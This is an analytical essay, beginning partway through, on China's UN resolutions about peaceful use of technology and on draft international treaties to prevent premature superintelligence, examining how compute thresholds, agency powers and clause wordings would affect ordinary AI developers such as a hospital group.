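- In April 2026 it put seven European organisations on its control list over arms sales to Taiwan, one day after the EU had announced sanctions that affected Chinese companies.

China sees no contradiction. It says that its controls protect national security and serve non-proliferation, and that most of them require a licence without forbidding sales or singling out a country. A ban on sales to the Japanese armed forces is reasonably consistent with the resolutions because it does not interfere with peaceful use. But the 2024 ban on gallium and the other materials applied to the whole United States, whatever the intended use. If every state has an inalienable right to exchange materials for peaceful purposes, that right should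 have covered American manufacturers of civilian electronics.

China's conduct suggests that it would not accept the right as a limit on its own licensing decisions. A rule that neither of the two largest AI powers would apply to itself is a poor basis for a treaty between them. The complaints of other developing countries are no less valid because of China's conduct. Botswana and the Maldives, for example, have no rare earths policy that would make their complaints hypocritical.

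### AI enters the argument

By October 2026 China was stating the right in its most general form. Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee on 8 October that "the peaceful use of science and technology is an inalienable right of all countries". China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that the speech also addressed military AI and called for a balance between security rules, technological development and peaceful applications.

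Taken literally, Sun's sentence is easier to accept than the resolutions because it covers only using technology, not receiving it. Few governments would deny that a state may run harmless AI systems on computers it already owns, but they disagree about whether anyone has to sell it computers.

The committee approved the fourth resolution at the end of October. The ministry's summary, in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), describes a resolution much like the earlier ones. The resolution upholds developing countries' right to use technology peacefully and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The summary does not mention AI.

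AI came up on 4 December, after the full Assembly had adopted the resolution, when a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that AI and other new technologies were advancing quickly while the gap between rich and poor countries kept widening. Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that the resolution made specific demands for lifting undue restrictions, and that a "technology iron curtain" of export controls had no public support. Guo said that the resolution had again passed with a high vote but gave no figure. States that voted for it endorsed a general principle, without necessarily agreeing with Guo about what it means for AI.

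The link still matters to anyone who wants a peaceful-uses clause in an AI treaty. If drafters borrow the words "inalienable right" and "fullest possible exchange", China could quote the clause against American chip controls, even if it was meant only to keep an international body away from ordinary AI businesses. The United States would then have a reason to reject a protection it might otherwise have welcomed. Drafters could avoid this by protecting the use of AI and leaving its supply to a separate article.

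Russia instead took its draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release of 25 November, reports that the draft endorses the UN as a forum for talks on how civilian AI can serve development. The text also covers support for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it.

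Russia sponsored the draft, and its deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, says the text stresses that AI must not be a monopoly of selected states or companies and calls for wider access for developing countries (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). This is much weaker than an inalienable right, because it doesn't specify who must provide the technology, and a government that refused to export chips would not be violating it. The UN's description, as EconoTimes gives it, mentions neither a right to AI nor export controls.

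Most of the reported objections had little to do with access either. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States did object to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Cuba wanted developing countries like itself to have a meaningful role in making AI and setting its rules. Zambia, which had voted for China's resolution in 2024, abstained on Russia's because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take part in the next global dialogue.

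## 2023–2026: What draft AI treaties promise to ordinary users

While governments argued at the UN about access to technology, researchers and campaigners wrote their own draft treaties on advanced AI. They wanted to stop anyone from building a system that humanity could not control. To do that, they also had to decide what everyone else could still do with AI, and their drafts differ on this even though they set similar thresholds.

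### Sharing AI and leaving it alone

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that reads X-rays. A treaty that promises to share the benefits of AI would help the hospital get one, perhaps from a richer country or an international fund. A promise of non-interference would let the hospital train its own without asking an international agency for permission. An agency could keep the first promise and break the second by giving every hospital an approved system and forbidding it to build any other.

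Most writing that compares AI with nuclear energy concerns the first promise, to share the technology. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) sort proposals for global AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Non-interference is not on the list, probably because it is a limit on an institution rather than a task for one. Klein and Patrick add that policy discussions in developing countries have focused more on AI's opportunities than on its risks. If those governments negotiate a treaty, they will probably ask first for a share of the technology, as they did with nuclear energy.

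### Three treaty texts

The draft treaties all use a compute threshold, measured in the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published the earliest of the three texts, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. In Article VII, states undertake to work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. This duty to facilitate is weaker than the NPT's, since states promise only to work on measures.

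Article XI of the same draft preserves each state's right to regulate AI more strictly than the treaty does, including systems below both thresholds. The drafters presumably did not want the treaty to limit how strict national safety rules could be. The article is worded like a savings clause, beginning "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right of any State", but it gives ordinary developers no benefit.

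*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that using anything like current methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency, which could refuse to allow them.

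That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The revision kept the thresholds but put the United States and China in charge. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a draft that still has fifteen articles and still relies on training thresholds.

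| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Annotated treaty, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Acknowledges benefits that advanced AI could bring once it is safer | Seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits | Same as the annotated treaty |
| Binding text | Work towards sharing benefits (VII) | No agency oversight of training below 10²² FLOP (IV) | The same exemption (IV), plus one for research on specific applications (VIII) |
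| Kind of promise | Duty to facilitate | Closest to a savings clause | Closest to a savings clause |
| Whom it binds | States | The agency | The technical body; Article VIII names nobody |
| Who may change thresholds | A future agency; the parties review the upper one yearly | The agency's staff, with a majority of a 15-member council | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes the change |
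| States outside the treaty | No special rule | Denied AI chips | Denied AI chips |

Like the NPT's preamble, the two preambles from 2025 promise access to benefits. A future agency could therefore use Robert Zarate's argument that benefits need not include the technology, and offer people approved services while restricting what they could build.

The exemption in Article IV of both 2025 texts is much more useful to an ordinary developer. It lets states and companies train models below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval" from the international body. Unlike Article IV of the NPT, it names the institution it restrains and sets a limit that a developer can check. It does not stop national governments from adding their own rules.

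None of the three texts contains a duty not to hamper economic or technological development. The two from 2025 protect confidential information and cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. But they let the international body request "any additional documentation" about a training run that developers must report, while inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may ask only for what they need.

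### How much ordinary activity the exemption covers

Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They calculate that sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, would take 7.3 days to reach it. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a university department or a small company might.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took about 300 times as much computation as the exemption allows. The European Union's AI Act limits its category of models "with systemic risk" to those above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1,000 times the exemption's limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws and bills, with figures ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

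Under the November text, if a developer's training run exceeds 10²² FLOP, the state must report all the training code and data, the developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The annotated treaty was nominally less strict. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run was considered approved, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

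Most people who use AI run models that somebody else has trained, and neither 2025 text contains an article that protects this use. Scher and colleagues clearly want it to continue, and they mention running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips. But any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. If the technical body decided it could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, so a company could lose its chatbot service without anyone accusing it of a violation.

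The Executive Council, on which only the United States and China initially sit, could also limit ordinary use by capping the world's annual production of AI chips. The stated aim is to allow the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". If demand for harmless AI services grew quickly, the council would in effect ration them. These controls may be justified if superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters think, but they affect much more than the training runs the treaty is meant to stop.

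The campaign group PauseAI would go further, with a proposed agency that would approve deployments (the release of AI systems for use) as well as new training runs above a certain size.

### What changed between the two 2025 texts

The annotated treaty restricted any research that would make frontier methods more capable or more efficient, and all research into AI other than machine learning. The November version restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general capabilities. This limit on the restrictions is valuable, but the technical body interprets it and can propose changes to it.

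Most states would have less say under the November text than under the earlier annotated treaty. The annotated treaty gave every party a vote in an annual conference, and any party could block an amendment to the main articles. Under the November text, the Executive Council can amend the whole agreement by consensus, while other parties may only make recommendations.

A state that disliked an amendment could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still take action against it, including military action, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Withdrawal is therefore a very weak protection for a country whose complaint is about medical software.

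The annotated treaty required the votes of two thirds of the council to exempt safe activities, such as medical technology, from the training limits. Lowering the training threshold required only a majority of members present and voting, so six votes could tighten the rules for everyone if the minimum of ten of the fifteen members were present. The November version made exemptions easier to grant by letting the director-general of the technical body approve them unless the United States or China objects.

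The November revision also dropped a small provision for sharing benefits. The annotated treaty had let states contribute voluntarily to a fund for beneficial uses of safe AI, among other things.

### States outside the agreement

Both 2025 texts reserve AI chips above the monitoring limit for parties that accept supervision, and presume that parties will refuse to sell any AI chips to outsiders. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as an incentive to join. They also argue that the agreement, unlike the NPT, cannot tolerate a few holdouts, because a single superintelligence built by a country outside it would endanger everyone.

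That reasoning supports tight control of large chip clusters, but the drafts would also restrict ordinary chips. Parties would need the international body's authorisation to sell outsiders those made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, including the chips in modern phones and laptops. The notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest that parties could, if necessary, ban outsiders from renting AI chips remotely or from connecting to AI models over the internet. The second ban would mostly affect ordinary users, who have no say in whether their government joins.

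The NPT is less restrictive toward outsiders, since it allows parties to sell them nuclear equipment if the material comes under safeguards. Scher and colleagues do propose a similar route for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. The drafters could offer the same terms to any outsider that accepts inspection.

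MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries did not join, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. If that is right, the coalition would have less need to cut off phones and chatbots.

### Is AI too general for a nuclear model?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every sector. Nuclear power, by comparison, supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons.

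Horowitz and Kahn give two further reasons. The first is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, one of which is needed to make a nuclear bomb. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China, and anyone can copy a trained model. The second is that nuclear weapons transform a country's position as soon as it has one, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines.

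The chemical industry is a good counterexample to the first objection. Like AI, it is vast and varied, and it supplies almost every other industry, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates it without requiring inspections of every factory. AI's generality therefore does not rule out an international inspectorate, although it makes the limits on inspectors more important.

Scher and colleagues borrow a good deal from that convention, including challenge inspections and much of their dispute procedure. They leave out its rule that inspectors must work in the least intrusive manner and include nothing like its article on economic and technological development, though these two provisions made the convention tolerable to ordinary industry.

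The chemical comparison has limits too. The quantity of a precursor needed for a weapon does not fall much from year to year, so the convention's lists can stay useful for decades. The drafters also fear that a developer could create superintelligence by accident while pursuing a commercial product, which a ban based on purpose, like the convention's, would not prevent. Both 2025 texts therefore presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

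A clause protecting "peaceful purposes" would undermine a treaty that limits AI training. A company training an enormous model to cure cancer has a peaceful purpose, but the drafters would still want to stop the training. An AI clause would have to define protected activity by the size of the training run or by what the system can do.

The dispute with Horowitz and Kahn arises partly because the two sides are addressing different things. Horowitz and Kahn argue mainly against a nuclear-style regime for AI in general. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The 2025 drafters are concerned almost entirely with superintelligence. However, their scheme depends heavily on chips, so the objection about smuggling and copying applies fully to it.

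### Why the drafters want room to change the rules

Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a substitute. A fixed compute threshold would soon permit the systems it was meant to prohibit. They cite an estimate that each year researchers need only about a third as much computation to reach a given level of capability. Some inventions bring faster drops, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which cut the requirement about sevenfold.

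Both 2025 texts address the concern that a narrow definition of AI would encourage developers to look for methods that fall outside it. In an emergency, the head of the international body could immediately change thresholds, the size of monitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Miotti and Wasil would similarly have states meet at least once a year to review the upper threshold, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who recommend a review every couple of months. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on a kind of system. Such a ban would not go out of date as a numerical threshold does, but somebody would still have to decide which projects it covers.

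The case for adjustable thresholds is strong, but the case for letting the international body lower the lowest threshold, which protects small developers, is weaker. The drafters also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. If that ban works, the thresholds will go out of date more slowly, and the body will have less reason to change them.

Critics fear that an agency able to change the limits of its own authority will keep expanding them. Scher and colleagues partly share this concern. They warn that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit, and they cite this as a reason to review major revisions carefully. But the agency could expand its authority a long way without a major revision, by using the easier procedure to lower the thresholds and restrict more research. They also concede that their definition of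 AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. The draft leaves spellcheckers unrestricted mainly because training them takes less computing power than a threshold that the agency can change.

The American and Chinese vetoes would restrain the safety body to some extent, because both countries have large AI industries that excessive rules would hurt. But either country could also veto a proposal to raise a threshold again, and users elsewhere would depend on the United States or China to object on their behalf.

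Scholefield and colleagues propose a different kind of discretion in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable". Much would depend on who bore the burden of proof. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous. An institute that paused every such model would stop some harmless ones. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe.

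### How the restrictions would end

An agency can also expand by keeping emergency powers after the emergency. The November text has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems, but add that leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. Both problems are serious, but waiting for progress on them could keep limits in force after the risk of human extinction that led states to accept them has passed.

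Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, which the parties would have to agree to. Finke wants the conditions to cover catastrophic effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control, so they could still become very broad. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose that period so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre, the fastest of which so far took about four months to build.

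The proposal does not promise to leave ordinary use alone, though Finke expects that people could keep using systems at least as powerful as today's. Its main protection is the expiry date. If the parties cannot agree on conditions within five years, the limits end unless they agree to a two-year extension.

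## Testing a clause on an AI body that widens its own reach

A treaty might create a frontier-risk body and let it restrict any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Because AI methods keep improving, the treaty might also let the body's council adjust that figure. If the council lowered it to 10²² two years later, anyone planning a training run between the two figures would need the body's permission, even though nobody had amended the treaty.

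The case is invented, but both figures come from Article IV of the annotated treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sets rules on training and lets the agency change the figures. The example depends on that power, because without it the council would have broken the treaty and a peaceful-uses clause would add little.

### What the lower threshold costs and whom it affects

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours and one of 10²² takes about 6,900. At $2 per chip-hour, lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP lowers it from about $1.4 million of computing to about $14,000. Few organisations would spend the larger sum without a business plan, but a university laboratory could pay $14,000 out of a small grant.

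The assumed speed suits Nvidia's H100, which is rated at nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips do not reach their rated speed in training, and Rahman, Owen and You assumed 30 to 50 per cent of it when they estimated costs in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024). Scher and colleagues evidently used the full rated speed when they calculated that sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At the speed assumed here, the same chips would take about 18 days.

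The assumed price is too low for late 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for 28 November.

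| H100 price per hour | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost of 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed) | $1.39 million | $13,900 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $1.63 million | $16,300 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $1.90 million | $19,000 |
| $2.95 (implied price, November 2026) | $2.05 million | $20,500 |
| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | $2.45 million | $24,500 |

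At any of these prices, the lower threshold covers projects that cost as little as a used car. The figures include only the chips for one successful run, not staff, data or failed attempts.

The change would hardly affect the largest developers, and those newly covered would all be smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the original threshold already covered models of that size. Rahman and colleagues found only a handful of models above 10²² FLOP in 2020 but hundreds by 2024. Of the 81 models above 10²³ FLOP that they examined, anyone could download 38, and 86 per cent of those 38 took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The new threshold would therefore cover many developers who let anyone download their models.

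Later counts are higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, and fewer than half of them were prominent enough for Epoch's main database. These totals build up over years, while the new rule would cover only future training, so they are better evidence of who would need permission than of how many would seek it each year.

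A body can also gain authority without lowering its threshold, because more models cross a fixed threshold as the industry grows. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A clause that stops the council from lowering the threshold does not prevent this expansion.

The rest of the example follows one newly covered developer, a group of hospitals that wants to train a model on its own scans using 5 × 10²² FLOP. The job takes about 23 days on 64 rented H100s and costs $102,000 at the November price. It needs permission under the new threshold, but needed none under the old one.

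### Four wordings applied to the same decision

Each of these clauses adapts a type of promise to name the body or limit its powers.

| Type | Wording in the invented treaty |
|---|---|
| Savings clause | Nothing in this treaty affects the right of parties to develop AI for peaceful purposes in conformity with its restrictions. |
| Duty not to hamper | The body shall carry out its work in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. |
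| Ban on unlisted measures | The body may take no measure that this treaty does not provide for. |
| Numerical floor | No measure of the body applies to training below 10²³ FLOP. Only the parties may lower this figure. |

Under the savings clause, the hospitals' government would argue that a right to develop peaceful AI means little if it depends on a permit. The body would reply that the clause only concerns how to read the treaty, and that the treaty expressly lets the council adjust the threshold. It would add that the hospitals can still train their model with permission. The body would probably win. The clause would help the government only if the power to adjust were vague. If the council could make adjustments "to address severe risks", for example, the government could argue for a narrow interpretation and ask what severe risk a model for reading scans poses.

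Under the duty not to hamper, the government can argue from facts about delay and cost. Suppose the body takes 30 days to answer an application, which is how long the annotated treaty allows before silence counts as approval. The wait is longer than the training run. If the hospitals have already rented their chips, leaving them idle for 30 days costs $136,000, more than the training itself. They could avoid that cost by renting after they get permission, but they might not find chips then. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip and that customers were unwilling to release what they had.

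The government could also say that the council cut the threshold further than the technology justified. At the threefold annual efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of progress would justify a ninefold reduction, to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A hundredfold reduction would require slightly more than four years of progress.

The body would answer that it needs a margin for error, that progress may speed up, and that any restriction hampers somebody. These are good answers, and "avoids hampering" leaves it plenty of room to judge. The government would probably not overturn the threshold under this wording, but it might win a shorter deadline or a simpler form for small developers.

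The ban on unlisted measures adapts Article XI(2)(d) of the CWC, but it binds the body and omits the words "or permitted". The government would say that the treaty provides for restrictions above 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the hospitals' project is a twentieth of that size. The body would reply that the treaty also provides for adjusting the threshold, and therefore for whatever threshold results.

The government's best reply is that a hundredfold cut is not an adjustment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar test for changes made by a quicker route than a full amendment. Its Executive Council has to examine whether a proposed change is really technical or administrative, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. A change that puts hundreds of new developers under the body's authority might well fail such a test, but the AI treaty would have to contain one.

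The ban works better against new kinds of measures. If the treaty covers only training and the body starts licensing the use of finished models, the government can quote the ban, and the body has no obvious answer.

With the floor, the government only has to compare two numbers. The hospitals' 5 × 10²² FLOP is below 10²³, so the restriction does not apply to them, however dangerous the council thinks such models are. The council's decision would still apply between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers of many downloadable models would need permission. The floor is deliberately lower than the original threshold, because a floor at that threshold would leave the council nothing to adjust.

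The body could still argue about how to count. The hospitals may have adapted a downloadable model that another company had trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Their own computation is below the floor, but the total is well above it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also later improvements and the computation used to run the model. The annotated treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. If the body controls the counting rule, it can in effect lower the floor without changing the number, so the parties should control both the rule and the number.

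The floor also has to cover every kind of measure. Both 2025 drafts require monitoring of chip clusters more powerful than sixteen H100s. A floor that applied only to training rules would leave the hospitals' 64 chips subject to that monitoring.

The floor is the only one of the four wordings that reliably protects the hospitals from a council with an express power to adjust the threshold. The other three are worth adding for narrower purposes. The ban on unlisted measures is the most useful of these, because a body that cannot move its threshold may look for other powers.

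### What the drafters have to decide

**Defining protected use.** Weapons treaties usually define protected uses by their purpose, but this does not suit limits on AI training. Governments worry more about capability, so a clause could, for example, protect any model that cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon. But the hospitals would have to know what their model could do before they trained it. Tests of finished models are also too unreliable to be the sole basis for legal protection. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test's prompts can significantly change the results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think its own evaluations can certify a system as safe.

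Drafters could instead protect particular settings, such as hospitals. The annotated treaty does this by allowing exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An inspector can easily confirm that a site is a hospital, but someone can copy the finished model and use it elsewhere. A company that wanted to build a general system could also set up a medical subsidiary to qualify. The approach suits narrow systems, such as one that only reads scans, much better than general ones.

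Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it is the only one of the four that the hospitals can check in advance, from their own chip order. Scholefield and colleagues accept it as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely. A sensible treaty would automatically protect everything below a compute floor. Above the floor, it would grant exemptions for settings where developers could show that their systems posed little risk.

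**The burden of proof** matters most for small developers, because the cost of proving safety does not shrink with the model. Suppose a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low, costs $50,000. At the November price, that adds about 2 per cent to the cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 244 per cent to the cost of a run of 10²² FLOP. Many small projects would stop even if the body never refused an application.

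Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, which is reasonable for the largest models and is also the practice in other dangerous industries. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Below the floor, the burden should be on the body, which would have to show that a developer had miscounted or had split one large run into several small ones. The developer would have to keep records that let the body check this.

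The council that lowered the threshold is a poor judge of whether it had the right to, but the annotated treaty mostly relies on its council to settle such questions. According to notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty's dispute procedure borrows from the CWC. The council can help settle a dispute or refer serious cases to the UN, and states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. A state has five days to answer another state's request for clarification, half the time the CWC allows.

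Five days makes sense when one government suspects another of training a forbidden model. It does not help the hospitals, because their complaint is about the body. The International Court of Justice often takes years to decide a case, so the binding arbitration in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement is a better starting point. An AI treaty could set up a standing panel of arbitrators with technical staff and give it 30 days to decide whether a project is below the floor. That deadline is realistic because the panel would check a calculation. A dispute about whether a measure "hampers development" would take much longer.

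While the panel considers a case, the restriction should have no effect on projects below the floor, because a ruling two years later that the hospitals never needed permission would help them little. The restriction should stay in force for projects above the floor, since a developer could otherwise finish a dangerous model during the proceedings. The panel should also be able to cancel an unlawful rule for everyone, so that each developer does not have to win the same case again.

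Emergency powers are the most obvious way around a floor. Both 2025 drafts let the head of the international body change thresholds in an emergency. Without such a power, a body that discovered a dangerous new method could not stop people from using it. But the power should apply only to a named method or type of model, so that a discovery about one training technique does not bring every scan-reading project under the body's control. The council should not be able to renew the measure by itself. The UN Security Council could still override the floor.

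### Can protected use shelter dangerous capability?

A numerical floor bars the body from inspecting anything below it, and developers could eventually build something dangerous below that level. Iran's enrichment plants raised a similar worry. The AI case is worse in one respect, because training keeps getting more efficient, while the separative work needed to enrich a given amount of uranium to a given level stays the same.

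With a threefold improvement each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²³ FLOP in about two years and with 10²² in about four. Finke also expects progress to continue under any compute cap because data and algorithms will improve. A permanent floor would therefore protect more capable models every year.

Cheaper chips contributed to this until recently. The average H100 rental price fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. That cut the cost of 10²² FLOP from about $46,000 to $19,400. Rental prices have risen since, so better methods now save money more dependably than cheaper hardware does.

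**Run-time compute** is harder to cover with a training threshold. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once, and neither counts as training. Run-time compute has also become cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of using models plunged in 2026 even as chip rentals became more expensive, and that usage surged. The price drop is weak evidence about efficiency, because Phillips attributes it partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, but a customer with a fixed budget can now buy much more run-time compute.

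Lowering the training threshold to 10²² FLOP would not solve this, since someone could still run an existing model a million times. A limit on run-time compute would solve it, but would restrict the ordinary users whom the clause is meant to protect. If the parties want such a limit, they should set it high enough to affect only very large operations and give it its own floor.

Released models are the most serious difficulty, because a developer who downloads one benefits from all the computation already used to train it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that downloadable models trailed closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Modifying one with 10²¹ FLOP would fall below every threshold in the example, taking about 694 chip-hours and costing about $2,000. The reported lag applies to models as released, so it does not show how much danger such a modification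 can add. Removing a model's safeguards can be enough to cause harm, even if the model becomes no more capable.

This is a strong argument against relying on a training threshold alone, but it does not favour the council's decision over the floor. The modifier's 10²¹ FLOP is below a threshold of either 10²² or 10²³. To control such modifications through training limits, the body would have to supervise projects that cost about $2,000, and it could not find most of them. It would do better to examine the most capable models before anyone releases them. Most of those models are already above the floor, so the body could do this without extending its reach to the hospitals.

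The objection is convincing against a permanent floor, because training is getting cheaper. But the body needs different powers to deal with run-time compute and modified models. Lowering the training threshold instead would mostly burden people who pose no danger.

### Keeping the floor up to date

The parties could meet that objection by reviewing the floor on fixed dates. If compute efficiency triples each year and reviews happen every two years, the floor would come to protect models up to nine times more compute-efficient than those the parties had in mind. Annual reviews would reduce that to three times. Finke considers a fixed term followed by a vote easy to verify and well supported by earlier treaties, but warns that developers could prepare for the date and that lobbyists would focus on it. Finke also expects opposing pressure from people who want to keep restrictions that are no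 longer necessary. Both groups would have reasons to influence a review of the floor.

The treaty must also specify what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the floor then stays the same, states that like it can block every proposal, and if it disappears, states that want stronger controls can do the same. A compromise would let the floor fall automatically in line with an independent estimate of efficiency gains, by at most a factor of three a year.

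Such a floor, starting at 10²³ FLOP, would fall to about 1.1 × 10²² after two years. That is barely above the council's controversial threshold, but the hospitals would still be protected if the new methods reached them, because they could train the same model with about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The floor would then protect roughly the same activity each year, even though the number had fallen. If the leading companies kept those methods from small developers, or the treaty banned research into efficiency as the 2025 drafts propose, the hospitals would need more compute than the floor protects. An automatic reduction should therefore be based on published methods that anyone can use.

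Temporary measures would let the body respond to sudden discoveries without waiting for an annual review. Their length could be based on the test-ban treaty, which gives its Director-General 60 days to evaluate a proposed technical change and its Executive Council 90 days to examine it. If the two periods run in succession, they take about five months, and a temporary measure of that length would give the parties time to study the danger and vote. It should then lapse unless they have lowered the floor. The 30-day limit in the 2025 drafts would push the body towards repeated renewals, which are harder for governments to watch than a single longer measure.

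Any voting rule must trade the ability to update the floor against security for developers. Unanimity would let one government keep an outdated floor in place, and the BWC talks show how easily that happens. A simple majority would give developers little security. Requiring two thirds of all the parties is a reasonable compromise, and it would protect developers considerably more than the annotated treaty, under which six council members could tighten the rules. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto too. That would protect their companies from an unwelcome reduction in the floor, but it would also let either government block a reduction that everyone else considered urgent.

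### Who could bring a complaint

All four clauses protect states. The hospitals have no rights under them and cannot start a case, so they would have to persuade their own government to complain. The government might refuse because it wants the body's help on another matter, or because it welcomes stricter control of AI at home. The annotated treaty has the same limitation, since a party may appeal to the director or the council when a decision takes too long, but the company waiting for the decision may not.

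Drafters who want to protect ordinary developers must therefore give them standing to bring cases themselves. Companies and individuals can already ask the European Union's courts to annul a decision by an EU institution that directly and individually concerns them. An AI treaty could let a developer ask the arbitration panel only whether its project is below the floor. This would keep the number of cases manageable, since a developer who disliked the body's general policy would still have to act through a government.

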